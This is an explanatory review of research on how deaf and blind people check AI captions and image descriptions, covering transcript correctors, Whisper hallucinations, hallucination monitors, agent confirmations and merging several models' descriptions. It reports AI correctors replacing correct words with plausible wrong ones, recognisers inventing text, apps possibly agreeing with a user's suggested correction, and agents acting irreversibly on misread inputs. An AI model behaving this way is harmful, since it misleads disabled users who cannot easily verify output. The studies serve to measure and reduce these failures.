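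Twelve deaf and hard-of-hearing people tried it with six hearing partners. Each speaker read five scripts of about 600 words, and the recogniser was trained after each of the first four. The median word error rate fell from 49.5% to 34.5%, and every speaker's captions improved. On the last script, the trained recogniser also made fewer errors than the untrained version for all 12 speakers, so an easier script does not explain the improvement. The recogniser was a small version of OpenAI's Whisper, and a larger one would probably have started with fewer errors.

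Hearing partners made an average of 72 edits or marks per session. The four scripts contained very roughly 1,000 errors, so partners dealt with only a small share, although one edit could cover several words. Some partners deliberately focused on recurring errors. The speakers recorded a median of about 43 sentences, or four and a half minutes of speech, not counting time spent reading prompts and re-recording.

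Some speakers did not want to burden colleagues with correcting captions, and some worried that an edit might change their meaning. A listener can mishear a word, and only the speaker knows which word they meant. Letting speakers undo edits protects against such changes but gives them something else to check.

### Asking the speaker to repeat a phrase

Speakers would have less to do if they only had to correct the doubtful parts of the captions. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) proposes a system in which software picks out a phrase it has probably transcribed wrongly, quotes the words on either side and asks the speaker to repeat what came between them. A language model then uses the repetition to edit only that phrase.

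The system's score, unlike an ordinary confidence score, estimates whether clearer sound would change the transcript. The researchers trained it by comparing transcripts of the same speech recorded by microphones near the speaker and farther away. This should stop the system from asking the speaker to repeat something when repetition would not fix the error, such as when it confuses two words that sound the same.

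In one recorded meeting, someone said "leave out the number buttons", but the transcript read "We have the number buttons". A deaf colleague would have had little reason to doubt that caption. The system asked about the start of the sentence, and the reply restored "leave out".

In meetings where the recogniser's word error rate was about 30%, the system removed 16% of the errors when the replies came from the speakers' close microphones, and 23% when a synthetic voice supplied them. Both results required a "burden" of about 6 per minute, where burden is the number of interruptions plus a twentieth of the number of repeated words. That is roughly five interruptions per minute of speech, which few people in a meeting would tolerate. At a burden of about 2, the system did no better than a language model that removed 6% of the errors by choosing among the recogniser's alternative guesses, without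 interrupting anyone.

All the replies were simulated. Real speakers might rephrase, forget their exact words or lose patience. Parashar and colleagues also warn that people whose accents are rare in the training data might be interrupted more often, but they did not measure this.

### Why a text-only corrector prefers the usual word

A language model can correct a transcript without interrupting anyone. But without a recording, it has to infer what the speaker probably said from the transcript and from what people usually say.

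In an example from *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, 2025), a speaker said "Cub bear teased his papa" and the recogniser got every word right. A language model trained to correct transcripts then changed "teased" to "asked". This may be because forms of "ask" appeared 424 times in its training data and forms of "tease" only 7 times.

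A simplified calculation shows how this can be a sensible guess. Suppose the recogniser writes "teased" 90% of the time when someone says "teased", and 3% of the time when someone says "asked". (These two percentages are invented.) When the transcript has "teased", the odds that the speaker really said "asked" are

(424 / 7) × (0.03 / 0.90) ≈ 2.

"Asked" is then twice as likely as "teased". A corrector that always changed "teased" to "asked" would be right two times in three, but wrong every time somebody said "teased". Rare drug names and unusual surnames are at risk for the same reason. The altered sentence also reads more naturally than the correct one, so a deaf reader has less reason to question it.

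Hernandez and colleagues therefore gave the language model the recogniser's confidence in each word, which was 0.99 for "teased". If the recogniser wrote "teased" for "asked" with that much confidence only 0.1% of the time, the odds in favour of "asked" would fall from 2 to about 0.07. The model that had the scores kept "teased".

| Word error rate | No correction | Text-only correction | Correction with confidence scores |
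|---|---|---|---|
| People with Parkinson's disease, shared sentences | 15.6% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| People with Parkinson's disease, individual commands and spontaneous speech | 9.9% | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| A separate collection of people with speech disorders | 10.8% | 20.0% | 10.6% |

The improvement in the first row was probably large because many speakers read the same sentences, so the model had seen them in training. On the separate collection, text-only correction nearly doubled the error rate. Using confidence scores prevented that increase but improved the transcripts only slightly. The 10.6% came from the best of 12 ways of calculating the scores, five of which gave worse results than leaving the transcripts uncorrected.

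### Repairs and damage

A single error rate can hide a lot of damage, because the words a corrector fixes offset the ones it breaks. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, separated the two:

reduction in word error rate = (words repaired − words damaged + extra words removed) / words spoken.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected transcripts with and without access to the recording. Some transcripts were its own first drafts and others came from a separate speech recogniser. The table shows how often Gemini introduced an error into a transcript that had none.

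| Correct transcripts broken | Own draft, text only | Own draft, with audio | Other recogniser, text only | Other recogniser, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian speech | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

In one medical draft, the text-only version changed the correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". Some of the other breaks were only spelling differences.

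The overall error rate barely reflected this. When Gemini corrected its own medical drafts, the rate fell by 0.88 percentage points without the audio and 0.79 with it. The audio made a clearer difference on the other recogniser's medical transcripts, where Gemini repaired 3.3% of the words with it and 2.1% without it. This may be because a model checking its own draft tends to mishear the same words again.

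The recogniser had also written "oxyconosol" for oxiconazole, an antifungal drug. Gemini restored the right name when it had the recording, but without it Gemini wrote "oxycontin", the name of an opioid painkiller. This did not change the word error rate, because one wrong word replaced another, but it is much worse for a reader because the error no longer looks like a mistake.

The text-only version also had stricter instructions about leaving words alone. These probably do not explain the extra damage it did, but they may explain some of the repairs it missed. The pattern also does not hold for every model. Voxtral, which seldom edited anything, did not consistently do less damage with the audio. OpenAI's GPT Audio made two of the three sets worse even with the recordings, introducing errors into 21% and 31% of their correct transcripts.

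Text-only correction can still reduce errors if the model is cautious. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, had GPT-4o first decide whether a sentence contained an error, then work through similar-sounding alternatives and check its reasoning. In their example, "bread a new generation of bakers" becomes "breed a new generation of bakers", a correction that can be made without the recording. The method cut errors by up to 21% in Chinese and 11% in English. In one of the Chinese tests, however, the share of characters missing from the transcript rose from 0.17% to 0.29%, and a deaf reader is unlikely to notice missing text.

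### Invented text in transcripts

Recognition software can also hallucinate text during a pause. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short interview recordings through Whisper in spring 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented phrases or whole sentences in 187 recordings (1.4%). One speaker described a boy who was about to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people.

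The researchers judged 38% of the affected transcripts harmful because they included violence, false personal details or false authority, such as invented web addresses. The share of transcripts affected was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Pauses are a likely reason for the difference, since 41% of the recording time for people with aphasia contained little or no speech, compared with 15% for the others.

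To find these cases, Koenecke and colleagues ran each recording through Whisper twice, looked for text that differed between the runs, and compared it with human transcripts. This would miss anything Whisper invented identically both times, so the true rate is probably higher than 1.4%.

By December 2023, Whisper invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. Software from five other companies invented no text for the same recordings, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison would miss recordings on which only the other systems fail.

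Newer tests have found the problem in other speech recognisers too. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four other recognisers wrote text for 25% to 36% of files that contained only noise, while a model trained to recognise uncertain sound did so for 4.5%. A recent version of Whisper still produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech, according to a 2025 study cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Developers also train other recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that this can spread Whisper's defects.

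Real speech can also trigger hallucinations. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, had people listen to 3,611 clips from companies' earnings calls and mark any text that did not match the sound. Each of the seven recognisers they tested invented text in 21% to 44% of the clips. The researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so these rates do not represent everyday use. All seven recognisers invented thirteen of the same words and phrases, including "thank you" and "okay", so a second recogniser may sometimes invent the same words as the first.

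### What a monitor needs access to

*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) uses the Whisper transcripts from this collection to test how well software with different kinds of access can detect hallucinations. The F1 score combines the share of hallucinations that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are right.

| Detector | Has a correct transcript? | F1 |
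|---|---|---|
| Language model | Yes | 58.7% |
| Language model | No | 32.8% |
| Classifier using measurements of the text | Yes | 62.8% |
| Classifier using measurements of the text | No | 37.7% |
| Classifier using Whisper's internal activity | No | 62.1% |

Without a correct transcript, both text-based detectors did much worse. A simple filter for phrases that Whisper often invents was barely better than chance, because people also say those phrases, such as "thank you". A detector that used Whisper's internal activity was more useful, probably because that activity still carries information about the sound, but it missed a third of the hallucinations, and 42% of its flags were false alarms. The language model, the text classifier and the internal detector all missed the same 12% of the hallucinations. Nearly all of these were single words such as "was", which nobody can identify as invented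 without the audio.

These results support the claim that a monitor needs evidence from outside the text, at least to catch errors that read naturally. A monitor can catch an obvious error, such as "Bread a new generation of bakers", from the text alone. GPT Audio's results show that having the recording is not enough if the monitor uses it badly.

Someone also has to keep the recording. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* that a Whisper-based medical tool from the company Nabla erased the original audio for "data safety reasons". More than 30,000 clinicians had started using the tool, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

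Nabla required clinicians to edit and approve the notes, so someone who had been in the room checked them. But a busy doctor could easily miss a plausible symptom in the notes that the patient never mentioned, and nobody could settle a later dispute by listening again. The sensitivity of medical recordings is a good reason not to keep them indefinitely, but a clinic could keep them for a few weeks, long enough to check a sample and deal with early complaints.

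### Interpreters' errors in medical notes

AI note-taking systems process the recording of a visit, so when there is an interpreter, they have both the original speech and the interpretation. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested whether two such systems used both. Three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out five visits containing 20 deliberate interpreting errors. The table shows how many of these errors ended up in the notes.

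| Errors in interpreting | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's or parent's words | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The clinician's words | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Total | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The remaining nine errors for system A and eight for system B did not appear in the notes. The study does not report how many errors the systems flagged, and none of the notes it quotes contains a warning.

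In one visit, a parent said in Spanish that a child coughed at night and wheezed, and the interpreter left out the wheezing. System A's note included the wheezing, so that system must have drawn on the Spanish, but System B's note omitted it. The researchers saw only the finished notes, so they could not tell whether the systems had misheard the Spanish or ignored it in favour of the English. The sample was small and scripted, and the systems may have changed since the test in August 2025.

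A correct note can also hide an interpreting error. In another visit, the clinician told the patient to take two Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter said every four. Both notes gave six hours, and the study counted the error as not passed on. But the patient had heard an instruction that allowed six doses a day instead of four, and nobody reading the note would know. The systems had both versions in the recording. If they had flagged the mismatch in the note, the clinic could have called the patient to correct the dose.

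## How blind people check AI image descriptions

A blind person who hears an AI description of a tin is usually holding the tin, whereas a text-only corrector has only the transcript. The blind person can feel the tin, shake it, scan its barcode or photograph it again. Each of these proxy checks catches some errors and misses others, and requires the user to spend time, give up some privacy or ask someone a favour.

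### The apps and their errors

Be My AI describes a photograph and answers follow-up questions. It is part of Be My Eyes, an app that also connects blind people with sighted volunteers. Microsoft's Seeing AI has separate modes for reading text, scanning barcodes, and describing scenes and colours. In the March 2025 survey by Garg and colleagues, 77% of the 86 respondents used Be My AI to identify products, 70% used Seeing AI and 38% used ChatGPT.

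Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 blind people in autumn 2023 about the AI errors they had encountered. In a bar that one participant knew well, Be My AI listed brands the bar did not sell. Seeing AI misread "10/01" on a work document as 1 October when the date was 10 January. It also read out the questions on a form without mentioning the blank spaces for answers. Only seven of the 26 used Be My AI, so the interviews mostly concern older software.

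Errors in older text recognition are often easy to spot. Participants knew that a web address ending in "dot corn" meant "dot com", and that "Heetos" were Cheetos. Language models tend to make more plausible errors. When Garg and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a blurred picture of a tin of kidney beans, it described sliced strawberries in syrup and added a brand name.

People in the survey reported completely invented descriptions least often of all the errors, and far less often than omissions. But a user can easily tell when a description of a lipstick leaves out the colour, and may never learn that it gave the wrong one. The survey therefore probably understates how often AI invents content or misreads the image.

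### Blur, framing and rotation

Garg and colleagues also measured how much poor photographs affect AI descriptions. They took 1,859 pictures of single products from VizWiz, a collection of photographs by blind people, and kept only those in which sighted people could identify the product. They tested two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two from 2024, Llama 3.2 and Molmo. They counted a description as correct only if it gave the product, brand and variety without a serious mistake.

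| Problem with the photograph | Pictures | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
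| Any problem | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

Blur lowered accuracy the most overall, though Molmo did worst on rotated pictures. The table does not give an error rate for everyday use, because the researchers chose the mix of good and poor photographs. Their prompt also asked for specific details and discouraged vague language, which may have encouraged guessing. Be My AI sometimes suggests taking a new picture instead. Newer models probably handle blur better, but no model can read an expiry date that is outside the picture.

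The people Sakib and colleagues interviewed tended to blame their own photography when an app was wrong, and these results partly support them. GPT-4.1 failed on 1.5% of the good photographs and 25.1% of the flawed ones. But sighted people could identify the products in the flawed photographs, so the model failed to use information that was there. Users who blame every failure on bad lighting will keep retaking pictures and may keep trusting the app more than they should.

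Blind people also get little help improving their pictures. Only six of the 86 survey respondents were very or extremely confident that they knew why a photograph was not good enough. Participants in the study by Alharbi and colleagues complained that Seeing AI announces which edges of a document are visible, but not which way to move the camera or how far.

### Touch, smell and context

A check is informative if right descriptions pass it more often than wrong ones. The odds that a description is right change as follows:

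odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | right)/P(pass | wrong),

where the two probabilities are the shares of right and wrong descriptions that pass. Suppose an app is right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. If 95% of right descriptions and 5% of wrong ones pass a check, a pass raises the odds to 76 to 1, or nearly 99%. If right and wrong descriptions pass equally often, a pass leaves the odds at 4 to 1.

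Touch can catch some errors in a description but not others. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants heard that a packet was possibly ice pops, but could feel corn on the cob through the wrapping. Another could tell beans from tomatoes by shaking the tin. Neither method would distinguish Coke from Diet Coke. Smell can distinguish coffee from oregano if the packet lets some of it out. These checks take seconds and add information that the camera didn't capture. But the user needs to know how the object should feel or smell, and the checks don't work for printed text or things out of reach.

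Blind people can check a description with even less effort by comparing it with what they already know. For *Say It My Way* (Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 11 blind people shared 418 interactions with Be My AI from a lab session and ten days of everyday use. When the app gave a bag of salad an expiry date of February 2024, its owner knew the salad could not be that old. But an implausible description can be right. A teacher in the study by Alharbi and colleagues doubted that there was a vending machine in the staff room until a coworker confirmed it.

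Users can't rely on context to catch an error when the wrong answer is as plausible as the right one. One respondent to the product survey said an app had identified tinned pears as peaches, to which her husband was very allergic. *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026), which draws on 19 interviews, describes one person who caught a wrong measurement only because they already knew the subject. When users know less about something, they need the app more and are less able to check it.

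Blind people give particularly little scrutiny to the text that AI reads from images. Zeraati and colleagues found that participants generally trusted this text if it matched their expectations, and one assumed that the app would not invent what was on a package. That assumption is more reasonable for software that copies characters than for a language model, which can fill in missing ones. A few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which they could not easily check.

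A user can sometimes check an answer by acting on it. The teacher asked Be My AI for the extension number of an office phone, then called the number and reached the school counsellor. This works well when the worst result of a mistake is an awkward phone call, but it isn't a safe way to check a medication dose.

### Barcodes

A barcode scan looks up a number in a database, so it does not depend on a model's reading of the label. It can show that a description names the wrong product, brand or flavour. But every tin of the same beans has the same barcode, which usually does not include the expiry date. A match also does not confirm the rest of the description.

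The main difficulty with scanning a barcode is finding it. Seeing AI beeps to guide the camera, but 27 of the 41 survey respondents who gave an opinion on this feature had mixed or negative experiences. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants spent about six minutes finding the barcode on a product from a Mexican shop, and then the app did not recognise it. For prescriptions, some survey respondents used ScripTalk instead, which reads an electronic tag on the medicine. This should be more reliable than photographing a curved bottle, if the pharmacy supplies the tag and puts the right information on it.

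### New photographs and second apps

A new photo can show information that the first one lacked. All four models failed on a blurred, sideways photo of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, with half of the "M" out of frame. Three of the four got it right when another photo, also blurred and sideways, showed the whole "M". In the diary study by Zeraati and colleagues, taking more photos resolved 66% of the cases in which the first photo didn't legibly show the necessary information.

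One person whom Sakib and colleagues interviewed takes three or four pictures from different angles and trusts the result if the app returns "bottle" three times. Three matching answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same model processes the same curved label each time. Turning the object and changing the background should help more than taking the same picture again. Most survey respondents needed two or three photographs to identify a product, and nearly half said it took two to four minutes.

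A second app may catch mistakes that only the first makes, but the two apps may be similar despite their different names. According to Garg and colleagues, Be My AI, Seeing AI and ChatGPT all used GPT-4-class models from OpenAI at the time of the study. Even models from different companies can agree on a wrong answer. Gemini, Llama and Molmo all identified a badly framed box of Sprite Zero as Pepsi, while GPT-4.1 identified it as Dr Pepper. Someone who checked three apps built on the first three models would have felt quite sure of the wrong answer.

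Disagreement between two apps is often more useful than agreement, since at least one description must be wrong or incomplete, but it doesn't show which. One person photographed a room with two apps and was left unsure whether an object was a clock or a hat. The user also has to send the picture to another company and remember the first app's description, although researchers have built tools that compare descriptions automatically.

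### Asking "Are you sure?"

Asking the same app again is quick and needs no new photograph. One of the people Sakib and colleagues interviewed liked being able to ask, "Are you sure that's a red shirt?" and hear that it was actually maroon. The second answer may be better, since a specific question can direct the model to a detail it overlooked in a general description. But the user cannot see the shirt, so they have no more reason to believe the second answer than the first.

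Asking the app whether it is sure gives it no new evidence about the shirt. The model still has the same photograph and the same training, and the doubt in the question may also affect its reply. Suppose, using invented figures, that the app's first answer has an 80% chance of being right, and that it stands by 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Hearing "yes, I'm sure" would then raise the chance that the answer is right to only about 82%.

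When blind people question an AI's description, the results are mixed. In a study by Zeraati and colleagues, Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, and a participant who knew roughly what dog beds cost asked whether it was actually $69.99. The app then gave the right price, but the researchers could not tell whether it had reanalyzed the picture or merely agreed. If it merely agreed, it might also accept a mistaken correction. In interviews by Alharbi and colleagues, Be My AI described a blind person's white cane as a hiking pole and did not change its answer when the owner questioned it.

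A neutral request, such as "read the price again, one digit at a time", is probably a better test than a question that suggests the answer. Asking several times can also reveal uncertainty if the answers vary. One participant repeated questions about black, grey and navy clothes for this reason. But if the answers all match, the app may just be repeating the same mistake.

Some of Alharbi and colleagues' participants wanted the app to warn them when a reading might be wrong, for example by announcing that it was 80% accurate, so that they would know when to find a person. Others thought this would slow them down. One objected that an app has no original to compare its reading with. Developers can instead estimate accuracy by testing the app on photographs with known answers, but the estimates may be too high for blind users if most of the test photographs are sharp and well framed.

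### How many errors people notice

The interviews show which checks people use and why, but not how often the checks work, because people can only report the errors they noticed. Success rates in diaries have the same problem. Participants in the study by Zeraati and colleagues judged most of their interactions successful, but they could have counted a wrong answer as a success if they didn't notice the error.

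Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, directly measured whether users detected recognition errors. Twelve blind and low-vision people received 15 household products at home, including Coke and Diet Coke and two flavours of sparkling water. They photographed each product with an app that gave a short label or "Don't know", and retook the picture until they got a label. They then said whether they thought the label was right and how certain they were. Later they went through all the products again.

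The app was right 76% of the time. On average, participants noticed 49% of its errors. They rejected a right label less than once per person in 30 trials. They were certain or very certain in 90% of the cases where they accepted a right label and 84% of the cases where they accepted a wrong one, so their certainty did little to distinguish right labels from wrong ones. Eight of the 12 participants nevertheless disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

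Practice did not clearly help. Participants noticed 51% of errors in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also decided faster in the second round. Some did learn from comparing products. One realised the app had made a mistake when it called both cans of sparkling water apricot.

The study had only 12 participants and their results varied widely, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Participants knew which 15 products were on the table and were looking for errors, which made the task easier than real life. But several products felt alike, and the procedure did not include barcodes, second apps or sighted helpers, which made it harder. The app was also much simpler than Be My AI, whose longer descriptions give users more clues but also more claims to check. The 49% is best read as a rough estimate of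 how often people can catch errors using touch, memory and some remaining sight, not as a detection rate for current apps.

Many blind people do not check AI image descriptions in everyday life. Hong and Kacorri asked participants about each app they used regularly, and in 9 of 20 cases the participant said they never verified its output. Some trusted the app, and others thought its errors were obvious.

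### Asking a sighted person

A sighted person can catch almost any of these errors because they can look at the object itself, turn it round and admit when they cannot read something. A remote helper sees only what the camera shows, but can tell the user how to move it. The helper may still misread a label, but the user can ask them to look again. Dey and colleagues also point out that a person is socially accountable in a way that an app is not.

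Friends and relatives are not always around to help. Be My Eyes connects users with volunteers, and Aira connects them with trained staff for a fee, but both take longer than asking an app. Half of the people in the product survey used remote sighted help at least weekly to identify products, yet more than half rarely or never asked a sighted person to verify a description. People seem to use helpers more as an alternative to AI than as a check on it.

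Privacy can favour either AI or a person. In the survey, 56% would use mostly or only AI when personal privacy mattered most, since a pregnancy test or a medical letter can be embarrassing to show someone. When data privacy mattered most, 47% would use mostly or only a person. One respondent reasoned that a human can pass information to a limited number of people, whereas an app may give more companies access to it. Some people combine the two. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants asked their father where to point the camera at a utility bill, so that the app would read the amount due without capturing the account number.

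The people Dey and colleagues interviewed valued making fewer routine requests to family and friends, and saved their requests for medical, financial and other high-stakes matters. Sakib and colleagues describe the same approach in a participant who would double-check medicine but did not care whether a can was Coke or Pepsi. This is sensible, but as Dey and colleagues note, it works only if users can tell beforehand which answers matter. Even a wrong description of a tin of fruit could be dangerous for someone allergic to peaches.

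### When an AI agent acts for the user

Besides describing images, an AI agent can fill in forms, send messages and buy things over many steps. Sakib and colleagues argue that the usual checks then fail. Taking photos from several angles doesn't help a user check a scheduling decision, and a volunteer called afterwards can't undo a sent message. If the agent makes a mistake in the second of ten steps, the later steps build on it, and the user may hear nothing until the agent has placed the order. Sakib and colleagues propose that agents explain each step, distinguish bad input from their own errors, and ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible.

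Sakib and colleagues base their prediction on six interviews about existing tools, not on watching blind people use agents. They also overstate the problem when they write that blind users have no equivalent of a sighted person's glance at the screen. A screen reader can read out a draft email or an order summary if the page is accessible. But listening takes longer than glancing, and a user who has to approve every small step will probably stop listening carefully. Limiting confirmations to irreversible actions is a reasonable compromise.

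Whether a user can judge a confirmation request depends on where its details came from. Suppose someone photographs an empty medicine box and asks an agent to reorder it. The agent misreads 100 mg as 200 mg, fills a basket at an online pharmacy and asks, "Shall I order 30 tablets of 200 mg for $12, to your home address?" The user can judge the quantity, price and address. If they know their dose, they can also catch the wrong dose. But if they took the photograph because they did not know it, the question repeats the agent's misreading, and approving it does not check the dose.

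A better confirmation would state that the dose came from a photograph and offer an independent way to check it, such as scanning the barcode, comparing it with the previous order or asking the pharmacist. The check would take perhaps another minute, which is reasonable for medicine but too long for a can of soda.

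## Showing blind readers where several AI descriptions disagree

An app can use its wording to show blind users which parts of a description to doubt, so that they could save their checks for the claims that most need them. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, first watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets whose pictures had computer-generated captions, four of which were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that some captions would be wrong, and told them that phrases such as "I'm not really sure" reflected the software's confidence.

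Participants still tended to invent details that made a wrong caption fit. Hillary Clinton had tweeted a photo of herself walking onto a stage, writing that she wanted to disprove people who think America's best days are over. The AI caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One woman reconciled the two by imagining that the skateboarder was elderly. She had told the researchers that she only half trusted the captions and normally asked her daughter about a picture before sharing it, but she would probably have retweeted this one as a photo of a skateboarder.

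MacLeod and colleagues then tested different wordings online with 100 blind and visually impaired people, who each rated captions for ten tweets. Some heard wording that stressed the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and others heard wording that stressed the chance of error ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat"). Half the versions used words instead of percentages, which made no significant difference.

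Stressing the chance of error made people a little more sceptical of captions that did not fit the tweet. Their average trust in those captions was 1.8 out of 3, compared with 2.0 under the positive wording. They also rated the captions less helpful for understanding the picture, at 3.4 out of 5 compared with 3.8. The published statistics appear to treat each person's four ratings as independent, so the evidence for this small effect is weaker than it looks.

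The negative wording did not make people more sceptical of captions that fitted the tweet. People who heard it rated these captions slightly more helpful than people who heard the positive wording did (4.0 against 3.8), although two of the four captions were wrong. One described otters as a swimming bear, and the other described pasta with pesto as food with broccoli. Wording also cannot correct a bad confidence score, such as the 98% the software gave when it identified an alligator on a golf course as a horse.

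### Merging nine descriptions

One warning for a whole description is even less useful now that a description can run to several paragraphs and may be mostly right. Many commercial models also do not provide their confidence scores. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, therefore used disagreement between descriptions to indicate confidence. Some blind people already run a photograph through several apps to compare the descriptions, and the prototype automates this.

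The prototype sends a picture and a question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro then splits the nine descriptions into single claims, groups claims about the same thing, and joins the alternatives with "or". It condenses the merged description into a summary with three lists: agreements, disagreements and "unique mentions", which are details that only one model gave.

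One of Chen and colleagues' examples describes a living room that has two white chairs and a coffee table with "a marble or glass or wood top". Users can choose how to hear the support for each claim, or turn that information off.

| Claim | Count | Percentage | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chairs are white | 3 of 3 GPT, 3 of 3 Gemini, 3 of 3 Claude | 100% | Well-supported |
| The tabletop is marble | 3 of 3 GPT, 2 of 3 Gemini | 56% | Moderately supported |
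| The tabletop is glass | 3 of 3 Claude | 33% | Poorly supported |
| The tabletop is wood | 1 of 3 Gemini | 11% | Very little support |
| There are books on the shelf | 3 of 3 GPT | 33% | Moderately supported |
| There is a television on the shelf | 3 of 3 Gemini | 33% | Moderately supported |

The summary would put the white chairs under agreements, the tabletop under disagreements, and the books and television under unique mentions.

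The counts are the most informative version because they show that GPT always described marble, Claude always described glass, and Gemini varied. "Marble (56%)" makes this split between models look like a majority for marble. A listener could also take the figure for the chance that the table is marble, when it is only the share of descriptions that mention marble. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often claims with that much support are right, so the percentages are not calibrated. The verbal labels are even less consistent, since 33% is "poorly supported" for glass but "moderately supported" for books.

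Five participants in the study preferred counts, four preferred percentages, two preferred words and four wanted no indicator. Several of those who did not prefer words found them ambiguous or confusing.

### Fifteen people and nine difficult pictures

Chen and colleagues tested the prototype with 15 blind and low-vision people who regularly used AI descriptions. The researchers chose nine pictures likely to produce varied descriptions. Three were hard for models to interpret, such as a map full of numbers; three were of poor quality; and three raised matters of taste, such as whether a shirt and trousers matched.

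For each picture, participants had up to four minutes to flag claims that were probably wrong, impossible to verify from the picture, or matters of opinion. Each participant used a single description for three pictures, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the merged description and summary for another three. The researchers then compared the flagged claims with the pictures.

| | One description | List of nine | Merged display |
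|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |
| True alarms (wrong or unverifiable claims) | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Share of these alarms that were right | 78% | 80% | 88% |
| Claims flagged as opinion | 1 | 12 | 13 |

The averages in the first row include false alarms, opinions and a few irrelevant comments. People raised 0.40 true alarms per picture with one description, 1.53 with the list and 2.02 with the merged display, which is about five times as many as with one description. The share of alarms that were true rose from 78% with one description to 88% with the merged display, but this rise could easily be due to chance, particularly as there were only 23 alarms with one description.

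People who heard a single description had little evidence for judging its accuracy. Of their 24 flags, 13 were about missing detail and five were about hesitant language. One participant thought a description of a graph about Taylor Swift's lyrics was very reliable because it never used words like "perhaps", although it was among the least accurate. When people heard several descriptions, about 95% of their flags cited an inconsistency.

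The fivefold increase overstates the benefit, however, because nine descriptions contain more errors than one. If one of the nine wrongly lists a wooden top on the coffee table, someone using the merged display can get credit for flagging that error. Someone who hears only one description will probably never encounter it. The study also counted the unreliable claims that people flagged but not those they missed, so it does not give a detection rate. A fairer comparison would ask everyone the same question, such as what the tabletop is made of, and count how many people were confident of a wrong answer.

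### Mistakes that several models share

People who judge claims by whether the models agree will miss errors the models share. One participant felt "pretty secure" about anything the models agreed on. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nearly all the tested models, including Gemini 3 Pro, listed Saturn when shown a drawing of the solar system without it. A merged display would present Saturn as a point of agreement.

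Models may make the same mistake because the same pictures lead them to rely on expectations. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each picture that a question was about and measured how much the answers of six open models changed. The models tended to be insensitive to the blur on the same pictures, with an average correlation of 0.40, and 0.37 for models from different families. The part of each model that processes images usually registered the blur, but on a sample of pictures where the models were insensitive, the answer changed only 2–11% of the time. Zhang shows six pictures that three models all got wrong with more than 99% confidence. The models were fairly small, although the largest was no more sensitive than a smaller version of the same model.

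Newer models also repeat their own errors. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) gave models 260 screenshots and asked where to click to carry out an instruction. The table shows how often a model chose the same wrong point on its second attempt.

| Model that made the error | Second run of the same model | Different model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 83% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64% | 29% |
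| Gemini 3.8 | 73% | 48% |

Disagreement with a second run would therefore expose only 17% of GPT-6.1's errors, while disagreement with Gemini would expose 61%. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) found similar repetition in a test where models followed a path and reported a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of a model both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence 42–74% of the time. Nine descriptions from three runs each of three models are not independent, and the prototype would probably work better with more models and fewer runs of each.

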